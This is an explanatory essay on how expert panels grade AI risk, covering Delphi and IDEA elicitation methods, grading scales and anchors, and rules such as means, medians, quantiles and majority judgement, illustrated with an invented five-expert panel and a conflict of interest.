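# Combining expert grades of AI risk: scores, rankings and conflicts of interest

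## What a panel does when it grades AI risk

In expert grading of AI risk, several specialists each judge how dangerous something is, or how well a company manages the danger, and an organiser combines their judgements into one result. The subject is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has reviewers give AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. A panellist is an expert whose judgement goes into the result, and an item is whatever the panellists judge, whether a risk, a model or a developer.

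Combining the judgements is harder than collecting them. Five people who have read the same evidence may well give five different answers, and two reasonable ways of combining those answers can rank different models first, or place the same model on opposite sides of the threshold at which somebody has to act.

### Why judgement, and why from several people

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI risk with flood insurance. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of the worst harms people fear from AI this way, because those catastrophes have not happened and good records of near misses are scarce. Waiting for them to happen would defeat the purpose of modeling the risk.

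Tests of the models fill part of the gap. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, can show, for example, that a model can find flaws in software. But the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they target and how well those targets are defended. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself. Someone has to turn the scores into an estimate, and Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of experts for this step as partly a way to make up for what the tests don't measure.

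Other fields have long been in the same position. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which draws on expert judgements about ice sheets and sea-level rise, lists nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanoes among the rare, severe events for which data always fall short. It also reports that risk analysis has relied on expert judgement for more than 50 years. The practice is usually called expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for the research itself. The warning applies with some force to AI, because experts with no tests or incidents to reason from have little basis for their judgements.

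The argument for asking several people is that their errors partly cancel. *The Wisdom of Collective Grading* (Lyon and Morreau, 2017) uses the stock example of guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. Some people guess too high and others too low, and the average is often closer than most of the individual guesses. Errors cancel only to the extent that they differ. If all the panellists have read the same papers and share the same blind spot, adding more panellists like them won't correct it.

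Opinions on AI risk also differ unusually widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried experts put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. The simple average of the two is about 0.13, which matches neither group's estimate, so reporting a single number can completely hide this kind of split.

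Experts usually do more than send in a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows a four-step protocol: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The organisers collate these, take the median (the middle value, which one extreme answer barely affects) and focus the discussion on points of disagreement. Each expert then gives a revised estimate, and the last step, aggregation, combines the estimates into a result.

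### Probabilities, grades, scores and rankings

The panellists' answers can take four forms, and much of what a panel can and cannot establish depends on which form the organiser picks.

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel gave an average probability of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. This estimate assumes that nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards.

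A probability is the most exact form of answer, but its exactness can mislead. Lohn asks the reader to picture a six-sided die with three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four might. Someone who must give a single probability of rolling a star may reasonably answer one in three, based on the visible sides. With the die, it is obvious how much is unknown, but an expert who answers "25%" about an AI catastrophe may have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any, and readers can't tell which from the number.

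A *grade* is one of a few ordered labels, such as "moderate" or "critical". Lyon and Morreau point out that panels like grades because each label covers a range of probabilities, so an expert can be confident that a risk falls within the range without being able to give a figure. But each panellist has to decide where one label stops and the next begins, and that dividing point is the panellist's grading standard. Two panellists with the same beliefs about a model can give it different grades if their standards differ.

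A *score* is a numerical grade. Saeri and colleagues used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on which dangerous capabilities received a mean score of 3.49. Anyone who averages a 3 and a 5 to get 4 assumes that the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are equal, which may not match what the labels mean.

A *ranking* orders the items from most to least risky, with no measure of how risky each one is. For example, it might put dangerous capabilities first, then competition between developers, then weapons and cyberattacks. A panellist can give a ranking directly, or the organiser can derive one from scores. The order can depend on which measure is used. In Saeri and colleagues' figures, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same mean score, 3.49, but the panel put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

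An organiser who collects scores can sort them into a ranking later, but can't recover scores from a ranking alone. Collecting scores is still not always the better choice, because people may make different mistakes when they score than when they compare. In the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), rankings derived from numerical answers typically contained more errors than the comparisons people made directly.

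### What the decision requires

If a regulator has the staff to examine only two of four AI models, a ranking is enough to choose which two. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical models of risk. Two such models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still show the same countermeasure to be the most valuable, and for setting priorities that agreement may matter more than the difference in estimates.

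A ranking alone can't show whether a model needs extra safeguards, because the models ranked could all be harmless or all be dangerous. The decision-maker needs a level of risk to compare with a limit. Jackson and colleagues add that rough or lower-bound estimates can be enough for setting priorities, whereas a safety threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

European rules give an idea of where such levels are used. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet certain duties under the AI Act, lists expert panels among the ways to gather background information on a risk. Developers who sign must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may express the estimate as a label, a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution. They must also define risk tiers,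 describe the safeguards each tier would require, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code does not assign that last decision to a panel, and its tiers are based on what a model can do, with risk estimates as an optional addition. But a panel that contributes to such a decision has to produce a level of risk, which a ranking does not provide.

### Order, level and separation

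How useful a panel's result is depends on its informativeness, which is how well a reader can recover the truth about the items from it. A result can be informative about the items' *order* (which are riskier than others), their *level* (how risky each one is) or their *separation* (how far apart their risks are). It can be informative about one of these without being informative about the others.

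An example with made-up figures shows the difference. Three models, X, Y and Z, have the following true chances of causing a severe incident within a year, and three panels report on them in different ways.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 8% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Grades | high | high | low |
| Estimates by an over-optimistic panel | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.05% |

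The ranking has the order right, but it doesn't show that X and Y are nearly level while Z is far behind, or that any of them is dangerous. The grades show the rough level of risk and the large gap, but not the order of X and Y. The optimistic panel gets the order and the proportions between the models right, but its estimates are ten times too low. If the limit for safeguards were 5%, that panel would let through two models that ought to be stopped.

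The optimists all err in the same way, but more often each panellist distorts their beliefs in their own way when reporting them as numbers. The literature calls this miscalibration. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores lie between 0 and 0.4. If each scores a different item, the lenient reviewer's item ranks higher whatever its merits, so the distortion makes the ranking unreliable as well as the scores.

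A test of a method may also cover only one of the three senses. Lyon and Morreau measured their simulated panel by how many of the ten most probable events out of a hundred it picked. This tests only order, so a panel could get a perfect score and still misjudge the level of every event. They could run the test because their program had assigned the true probabilities beforehand. Nobody knows the true probabilities for AI risk (the first line of the table above), so evidence about which method is more informative comes from simulations and from tasks with known answers. That evidence applies to AI risk only if panellists make roughly the same kinds of errors when they grade it.

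### Five experts and four models

In this invented example, five experts, E1 to E5, grade four models, P, Q, R and S, for the risk of severe misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to do grave harm. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). E5 works for the company that developed P. The panel as a whole gives each model one collective grade, and any model with a collective grade of 4 or more must have extra safeguards.

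| Panellist | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| E4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| E5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Nobody gives R or S more than a 2, so the dispute is about which of P and Q is riskier (a question of order) and whether either reaches 4 (a question of level). A method that handles one of these questions well may not handle the other well.

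In the table, E3 and E5 rank the models identically (Q, P, R, S), but E5 grades both P and Q one step higher. E5 may think the two models are more dangerous than E3 does, or may agree about the danger but have a lower standard for a 4 and a 5. We can't tell which from the grades. E1 and E2 put P two steps above Q, while the others put Q one step above P. Adding up the scores gives weight to that larger gap, while using only the rankings ignores its size.

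E5's job gives E5 a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome that could sway a panellist's judgement, whether or not it does. Having a conflict of interest does not imply that E5 is dishonest. Saeri and colleagues likewise note, under competing interests, that some of their panellists may hold posts in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but they do not claim that the posts changed anyone's answers.

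E5 has a stake in the result because a collective grade of 4 for P would burden E5's employer with extra safeguards. If a competitor makes Q, a high grade for Q would burden that competitor. E5 grades P one step below Q, which could reflect this stake, but E3 and E4 do the same, and the example gives neither of them a tie to any developer. E5 also gives P a 4, higher than the 3 it gets from E3 and E4. That 4 could be E5's honest opinion, or E5 might privately think that P deserves a 5. E5 may also have seen safety tests of P that no outsider has seen, in which case the panellist with the stake also knows the most about the model.

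## Writing the question and the scale

The organiser of the invented panel could have prevented much of the doubt about what E3's and E5's grades mean by telling the five experts how many years to think about, which safeguards to assume, and how many deaths make a harm catastrophic. Because nobody did, each expert has to guess, and their guesses may differ.

Before collecting any grades, the organiser must decide what the panellists are judging, over what period and under which assumptions, what each grade means, and whether to ask for one grade or a probability for every grade. Saeri and colleagues faced all of these choices and explained most of them in a supplement, so their study is useful for seeing how each choice affects the answers.

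### How the 2026 Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran theirs from September to November 2025. In September, the panellists gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In both October and November, they saw how the group had answered, read the others' comments with the names removed, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

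Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Some volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that these volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general. They add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The panellists judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, and they did this twice. The "business as usual" scenario had no new safeguards aimed at AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

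| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Panellists with this expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
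| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% | 71 |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The panellists also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

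The panel never estimated the chance that at least one of the catastrophes will happen by 2030, so "18 of 24" does not mean that one is nearly certain. Nobody can calculate that chance by multiplying or adding the separate percentages, because the catastrophes probably depend on one another. Saeri and colleagues also describe the 10% line as a convenient reference level, and say that small changes to the wording of the scale could push a risk across it.

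Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew, so each risk was rated by a different group, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (see the last column of the table). This keeps out uninformed guesses but makes the risks harder to compare, because people may be especially worried about their own field. A separate question provides a partial check, since every panellist could choose the three risks that concerned them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%, which fits the severity ratings fairly well. Overreliance on AI is a clear exception, ranking eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

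An organiser who wants every panellist to grade every item, as in the invented panel, should at least let them answer "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but neither of those answers, a difference they thought very important. Without those options, the data would not distinguish a hesitant toxicologist from a lawyer with no view on toxicology.

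### Choosing the item

A broad item is quick to grade, but panellists may have different events in mind. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a lone attacker with off-the-shelf tools. Saeri and colleagues accepted this ambiguity because narrower items would have meant more work than panellists could manage over three rounds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes the opposite approach and splits a cyberattack into parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Each part is easier to estimate than the whole, and the organiser can match it to a test of the model's abilities. But splitting can make the answers worse. A list of specific routes into a network will leave some out, while an expert who estimates the overall chance that a state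 hacking group gets in can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out. Experts may also picture a different mechanism at each step, so the combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind. The paper's working rule is to split until an expert can estimate each part, and to stop earlier where data show how often a step succeeds but not why.

Items can also overlap. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This does little harm if a reader takes each risk by itself, but a reader who treats the two as separate dangers may count the same catastrophe twice.

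The clearest failure in the study was that one of the 24 risks, AI welfare, didn't fit the scale. AI welfare is the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer or have rights, and none of the scale's ten areas of harm included harm to an AI system. The organisers told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The panellists' comments showed that they found this difficult, and when they assigned responsibility they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. They could do this only because they had collected written reasons along with the ratings.

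### Setting the period and the scenario

Suppose two panellists agree that a model has a 5% chance each year of causing a severe incident. One thinks about the coming year and answers 5%. The other thinks about the next five years and answers 23%, because the chance of five years without an incident is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The organiser sees a large disagreement, even though both answers come from the same estimate of the yearly risk.

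Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. They thought that three years would tie the answers too closely to what AI can do today, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. The cyberattack models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cover only the next twelve months. That suits a decision about releasing a particular AI model, and it lets experts rely on the record of past attacks. Doing so biases the estimates towards familiar kinds of attack. The paper describes this bias as tolerable because wholly new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over one year.

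Panellists need to know whether to add up harm over the stated period. One panellist in the Delphi study, writing about discrimination by AI, thought that pragmatic mitigations would struggle to keep losses under $20 billion a year. One year of losses at that rate is well below the study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss, but five years of them reach it. The scale's anchors give dollar amounts but don't specify whether they apply to annual or cumulative losses.

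The scenario sets out what panellists should assume about everyone else's behaviour. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the pragmatic mitigations scenario in a single sentence, because a more specific description, such as a share of GDP spent on safety, could have anchored panellists to a number whose real meaning even experts wouldn't know. They concede that different panellists may therefore have imagined different policies. Under this scenario, mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, and the estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that started highest. Perhaps the panel thinks those risks are easier to reduce, or perhaps high estimates have more room to fall. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and the vague scenario makes it harder because nobody knows which mitigations the panellists had in mind.

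For a panel that grades individual models, I would expect most of the trouble to come from safeguards.

E1 may be grading P with its filters removed, while E3 may be grading the product customers use, with the filters on. Either version is sensible to grade, but the question has to specify which one. The questions in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* are much more specific. A typical one describes the hardest coding task that an imaginary AI model can solve. Experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware.

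The question should also state what to compare the harm with. One Delphi panellist gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. It is then unclear whether to count all of those deaths or only the ones that the alternative would have prevented. In the cyberattack models, experts avoid this problem by first estimating the risk without AI and then estimating how much AI adds.

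### Anchoring the grades

An anchor is a concrete description of what a grade stands for. Saeri and colleagues adapted theirs from existing scales of AI harm. For deaths and injuries and for financial loss, they were:

| Grade | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
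| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The scale has no grade for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic range originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tried out the survey while thinking aloud found this too low. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the panel would have been forecasting a level of damage that had already occurred. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the gap because a sixth grade would have made the survey more tiring. They could have closed the gap without a sixth grade by extending grade 4 to $100 billion.

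The two columns also don't quite match. Grade 4 starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per person. Grade 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per person. A panellist who thinks mainly about money will therefore reach "catastrophic" sooner than one who thinks mainly about deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that their scale puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same grade as more than 1 million deaths, though it might belong closer to 100 million. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale. A panel that grades only one kind of harm can avoid most of these problems by using anchors for that kind alone.

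Other forecasts show how much an anchor matters. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's figures. But one of those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's threshold was 1 million. The participants also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but it would be badly misleading to compare the two results without accounting for what each meant by "catastrophe".

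### Why words alone aren't enough

Experts in the same field can mean very different probabilities by words like "likely". Morgan gives an example in a talk that draws partly on his *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). Members of the executive committee of the board of scientists that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by a factor of about 10,000 in the lowest probability they would call "likely". They differed by a factor of more than 100,000 in the highest probability they would call "not likely". The two ranges overlapped, so one member could call a probability likely when another called it not likely.

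*Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a milder case. In 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. When participants in a forecasting workshop put a number on that phrase, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

A probability word can also be vague to a single person. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues treated a word such as "probable" as fitting each probability to some degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For one person, "probable" might fit 75% completely, 55% somewhat and 20% not at all. They ran two experiments in which people compared pairs of options, and used the comparisons to draw a curve for each word showing how well it fits each probability. If the fit declines gradually, a panellist whose belief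 falls near the edge of a grade has no firm reason to choose one side over the other.

There is some evidence, however, that probability words have fairly stable typical meanings. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways and got very consistent results, both across the methods and with earlier work. It found that "probable" and "likely" meant the same thing. But individuals can differ from the group, and a panel of five can easily include two people whose interpretations are far from typical in opposite directions.

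The usual remedy is to give each term a probability range. The *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends a standard scale, adapted from one that climate scientists use, on which "likely" means 66 to 90%, "unlikely" means 10 to 33%, and "extremely unlikely" means 1 to 5%. This makes panellists' answers comparable, but the terms can still mislead readers. The Delphi panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would count as "unlikely", which sounds far more reassuring than the number, so it's safer to print the number next to the term.

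### One grade, or a probability for every grade

Even with perfect anchors, experts asked for a single grade can differ in how they reduce their uncertainty to one number. Suppose E3 thinks there is a 60% chance that misuse of P will do minor harm (2), a 20% chance of substantial harm (3) and a 20% chance of catastrophe (5). The most likely grade is 2. The average, weighted by probability, is 2.8, which rounds to 3. The worst outcome that E3 takes seriously is 5. In the table, E3 gives P a 3 and E1 gives it a 5. They could hold the same beliefs, with E3 reporting the average and E1 reporting the worst outcome.

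The easiest solution is to say which of these the panellist should report. Collecting the whole spread, as Saeri and colleagues did, is more informative, because a single category doesn't show how unsure a panellist is or how much weight they put on the worst case. The spread also gives the chance of catastrophe directly, which a mean severity does not. But it takes more effort, since a panellist who knew all 24 risks would have had to fill in 240 boxes for severity alone.

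EFSA offers something in between. Under *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, experts who can give a probability or a range should do so, and those who can't may choose from the standard categories. They choose two or more if one would overstate what they know, and can choose all nine if they know nothing. For a panel on AI models, this would let E3 answer "2 to 5" for P.

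With all the choices made, the question to the five experts might read: "How much harm will people cause in total by misusing model P in the twelve months after its release, beyond what they would have caused without it, if its developer keeps its current safeguards and adds no others? Divide 100 points among the five grades below." The wording is clumsy, but if two panellists answer it differently, they probably disagree about P rather than about what the question means.

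### Estimating alone, then together

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes a four-step protocol for experts to follow when answering a question. It is called IDEA, after the initials of its steps.

In the investigate step, the experts receive background material, including incident reports and figures on how often similar attacks have succeeded. They also get advice on forecasting and short exercises in judging probabilities. Working alone, they then give four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts think about how wrong they could be.

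Experts may accept whatever figures the organiser gives them. The researchers tested this on one cybersecurity expert by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of past cases to compare against.

In the discuss step, people with a strong forecasting record question the experts' reasoning, without aiming for consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in biotechnology, did not seek consensus either. Its participants shared information and clarified terms, but their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds. In the estimate step that follows, experts are free to keep their first answers.

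Experts have to give their first estimates before the discussion, because group pressure can change them. If E5, who works for P's developer, opened a meeting by saying that P deserves a 4, the others might defer to E5, who may have seen tests that they haven't. The organiser would then record five 4s, and would never learn that two of the experts had privately thought 5 and two had thought 3. Averaging those answers would cancel no errors, since all five would be E5's. With the first estimates on file, the organiser can see who changed their score and check whether they had a reason. EFSA's experts followed the same rule in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, where they had nearly five weeks to judge 52 combinations of treatments and microbes without discussing their answers.

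*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for medical researchers, describes two methods for the aggregate step. The simpler is to average the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. The other is to turn each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and mix the distributions with equal weight, which may do better but takes more work. The AI risk models use the second method. Even so, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cautions that its estimates probably understate the total risk where rare events cause most of the damage, because experts give their uncertainty about an average rather than the full range of possible outcomes. It recommends modelling such extreme cases separately.

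One AI risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field under attack, and few people do. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, attribute the slow spread of structured methods in conservation to a lack of examples that fit ordinary deadlines and budgets. A panel that grades four models needs far fewer estimates than a full risk model does, so it has time to collect the first grades privately, hold one discussion and collect the grades again.

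## Combining grades as scores

Suppose the experts have finished their discussion and the grades in the invented panel's table are final. The organiser has twenty grades and needs four, one for each model. In score-based aggregation, the organiser combines each model's five grades into a collective grade. There are several reasonable rules for doing this, and they lead to different conclusions about whether Q needs extra safeguards.

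### Means, medians and quantiles

The *mean* is the sum of the grades divided by the number of panellists. P's grades add up to 20, so its mean is 4.0. Q's add up to 19, so its mean is 3.8. The threshold for extra safeguards is 4, so by the mean only P needs them.

In order, P's grades are 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and Q's are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. The *median*, or middle grade, is 4 for both, so by the median both models need safeguards. A panel with an even number of members has two middle grades, which may differ. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) mentions three options, which are always taking the lower one (or always the higher), accepting anything between the two, or choosing at random. Taking the higher grade is the cautious choice for a safety threshold.

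A *quantile rule* lets the organiser use a grade other than the median. The organiser chooses a number *p* between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the number of panellists, rounds up, and takes the grade at that position, counting from the lowest. With five panellists, *p* = 0.5 gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the rule takes the third-lowest grade, the median. With *p* = 0.8 the rule takes the fourth-lowest grade, and with *p* = 0.2 it takes the lowest.

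| Rule | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantile rule, *p* = 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantile rule, *p* = 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Dietrich and List give a democratic argument for the median that goes back to the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. A majority of the panel thinks the median grade is not too high, and a majority thinks it is not too low. For P, three experts gave a 4 or more (E1, E2 and E5) and three gave a 4 or less (E3, E4 and E5). No other grade has majorities on both sides.

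A regulator who would rather demand some unnecessary safeguards than miss a dangerous model may want a high *p*. With *p* = 0.8, at most one of the five panellists can have given a higher grade than the collective one. But the regulator has to choose *p* before seeing the grades, because P's collective grade can be 3, 4 or 5 depending on *p*, and anyone who chooses *p* afterwards is in effect choosing the grade.

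The median is also less sensitive to extreme answers, so panellists gain less by exaggerating. Dietrich and List give the example of the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 on about 800 people guessing the weight of an ox at a fair. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of a million pounds would have made the mean useless but barely changed the median. This advantage is smaller on a five-grade scale, where one member of a five-person panel can shift the mean by at most 0.8.

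When a panel is split, the median can be less stable than the mean. Two experts gave P a 3, two gave it a 5, and E5 gave it a 4. If E5 changed that grade to 5, the median would rise from 4 to 5, but the mean would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2.

### When the median finds the right grade

Dietrich and List prove that the median gets more accurate as a panel grows if the panellists judge independently, are equally good, and each have a less than 50% chance of grading too low and a less than 50% chance of grading too high. Someone who gives the right grade only 30% of the time, and is too low 35% of the time and too high 35% of the time, meets this standard. The median of five such panellists is right about 53% of the time, and the median of 25 about 88% of the time.

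Dietrich and List themselves call these conditions very unrealistic. Panellists talk to each other and read the same evidence, which may mislead all of them at once. For this case, Dietrich and List prove a weaker result. If situations that help panellists judge correctly are more likely than situations that mislead them to the same degree, a bigger panel is still more accurate than a small one, but its accuracy levels off below 100%. AI risk panels are surely in this position, since so much of what their members know comes from the same few tests and papers.

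If most panellists err in the same direction, the median will too, and a different quantile can be more accurate. For a panel that underestimates risk, the quantile *p* should be above 0.5, by an amount that depends on the strength of the bias. The organiser would need to compare the panel's past grades with the truth to work out that amount, but for catastrophic AI risks there is no record to compare them with.

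### Breaking ties with majority judgement

P and Q both have a median of 4. This tie doesn't matter if the only question is whether each model reaches the threshold, but a regulator with time to examine only one needs a ranking.

Balinski and Laraki devised a voting method called *majority judgement* that breaks such ties without averaging. The organiser removes one median grade from each tied item, finds the medians of the remaining grades, and repeats this until the medians differ. When an even number of grades remains, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median.

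| Step | P's grades | Q's grades | P's median | Q's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove a 4 from each | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove a 3 from each | 3, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |

P comes first, as it does by the mean.

Using the lower middle grade makes sense in an election, where high grades are praise and the lower one is harder to earn. On a risk scale, high grades are bad, and a cautious organiser might prefer the upper middle grade. P still beats Q with the upper grade, but one step earlier, by 5 to 4. The choice can change the order of other models. Suppose one model has the grades 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 and another has 3, 3, 4, 4, 4. Both have a median of 4 and a mean of 3.6. After removing a 4 from each, the lower middle grades are 2 and 3, so the second model ranks as riskier. The upper middle grades are 5 and 4, so the first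 does. Because the order depends only on the convention, the organiser should fix it beforehand. If the panel is there to catch possible catastrophes, the upper grade seems the better choice, because it ranks the model with two 5s as riskier.

### What the steps between grades are worth

The median, the other quantiles and majority judgement only require grades to be ordered from low to high, while the mean also requires a measure of how far apart they are. As Dietrich and List point out, nobody can average "likely" and "unlikely", or an A and a C, without first turning them into numbers.

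The choice of scale doesn't always affect an average. A set of temperatures has the same average in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, because a degree is the same size throughout each scale. But earthquake severity can be measured on a linear scale or on a logarithmic one, where each step multiplies the size of the quake. If the choice between them is arbitrary, the average severity depends on which scale was chosen.

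The safeguards in the invented example depend on such a choice. Suppose the organiser thinks "catastrophic" should count for more and writes it as 6 instead of 5. Q's mean rises to (3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 6) ÷ 5 = 4.0, and Q now needs safeguards. If the organiser writes it as 4.5, P's mean falls to 3.8 and neither model needs them. The experts' grades are the same in both cases. In general, P reaches the threshold if the step from 4 to 5 is at least as large as the step from 3 to 4, and Q reaches it if the step from 4 to 5 is at least twice as large.

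The order of P and Q is more reliable, because P's mean will be higher whatever numbers the organiser uses, as long as worse grades get higher numbers. If we line up their grades from best to worst, P's grade is at least as bad as Q's at every position and worse at the fourth.

On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, each grade from 2 upwards starts at a financial loss at least 100 times as large as the one below. Suppose a 1 stands for a loss of $1,000, a 3 for $10 million, a 4 for $1 billion and a 5 for $100 billion. Averaging the grades is then roughly like averaging the number of zeros in each loss. If every panellist answers 3, the mean is 3 and the expected loss is $10 million. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, the mean is still 3, but the expected loss, with equal weight for each panellist, is $50 billion, which is 5,000 times as much.

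With the same dollar values, the five experts' grades imply an expected loss of about $40 billion for P and $20 billion for Q, even though the two models' mean grades are close (4.0 and 3.8). Nearly all of the difference in expected loss comes from P having two 5s and Q having one.

The median doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. If five experts grade a model 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, the median is 2, "minor", although two of them expect a catastrophe. Their grades do at least raise the mean, to 3.2. If the decision depends mainly on the worst outcomes, the organiser should ask the experts for the probability of those outcomes and report it separately.

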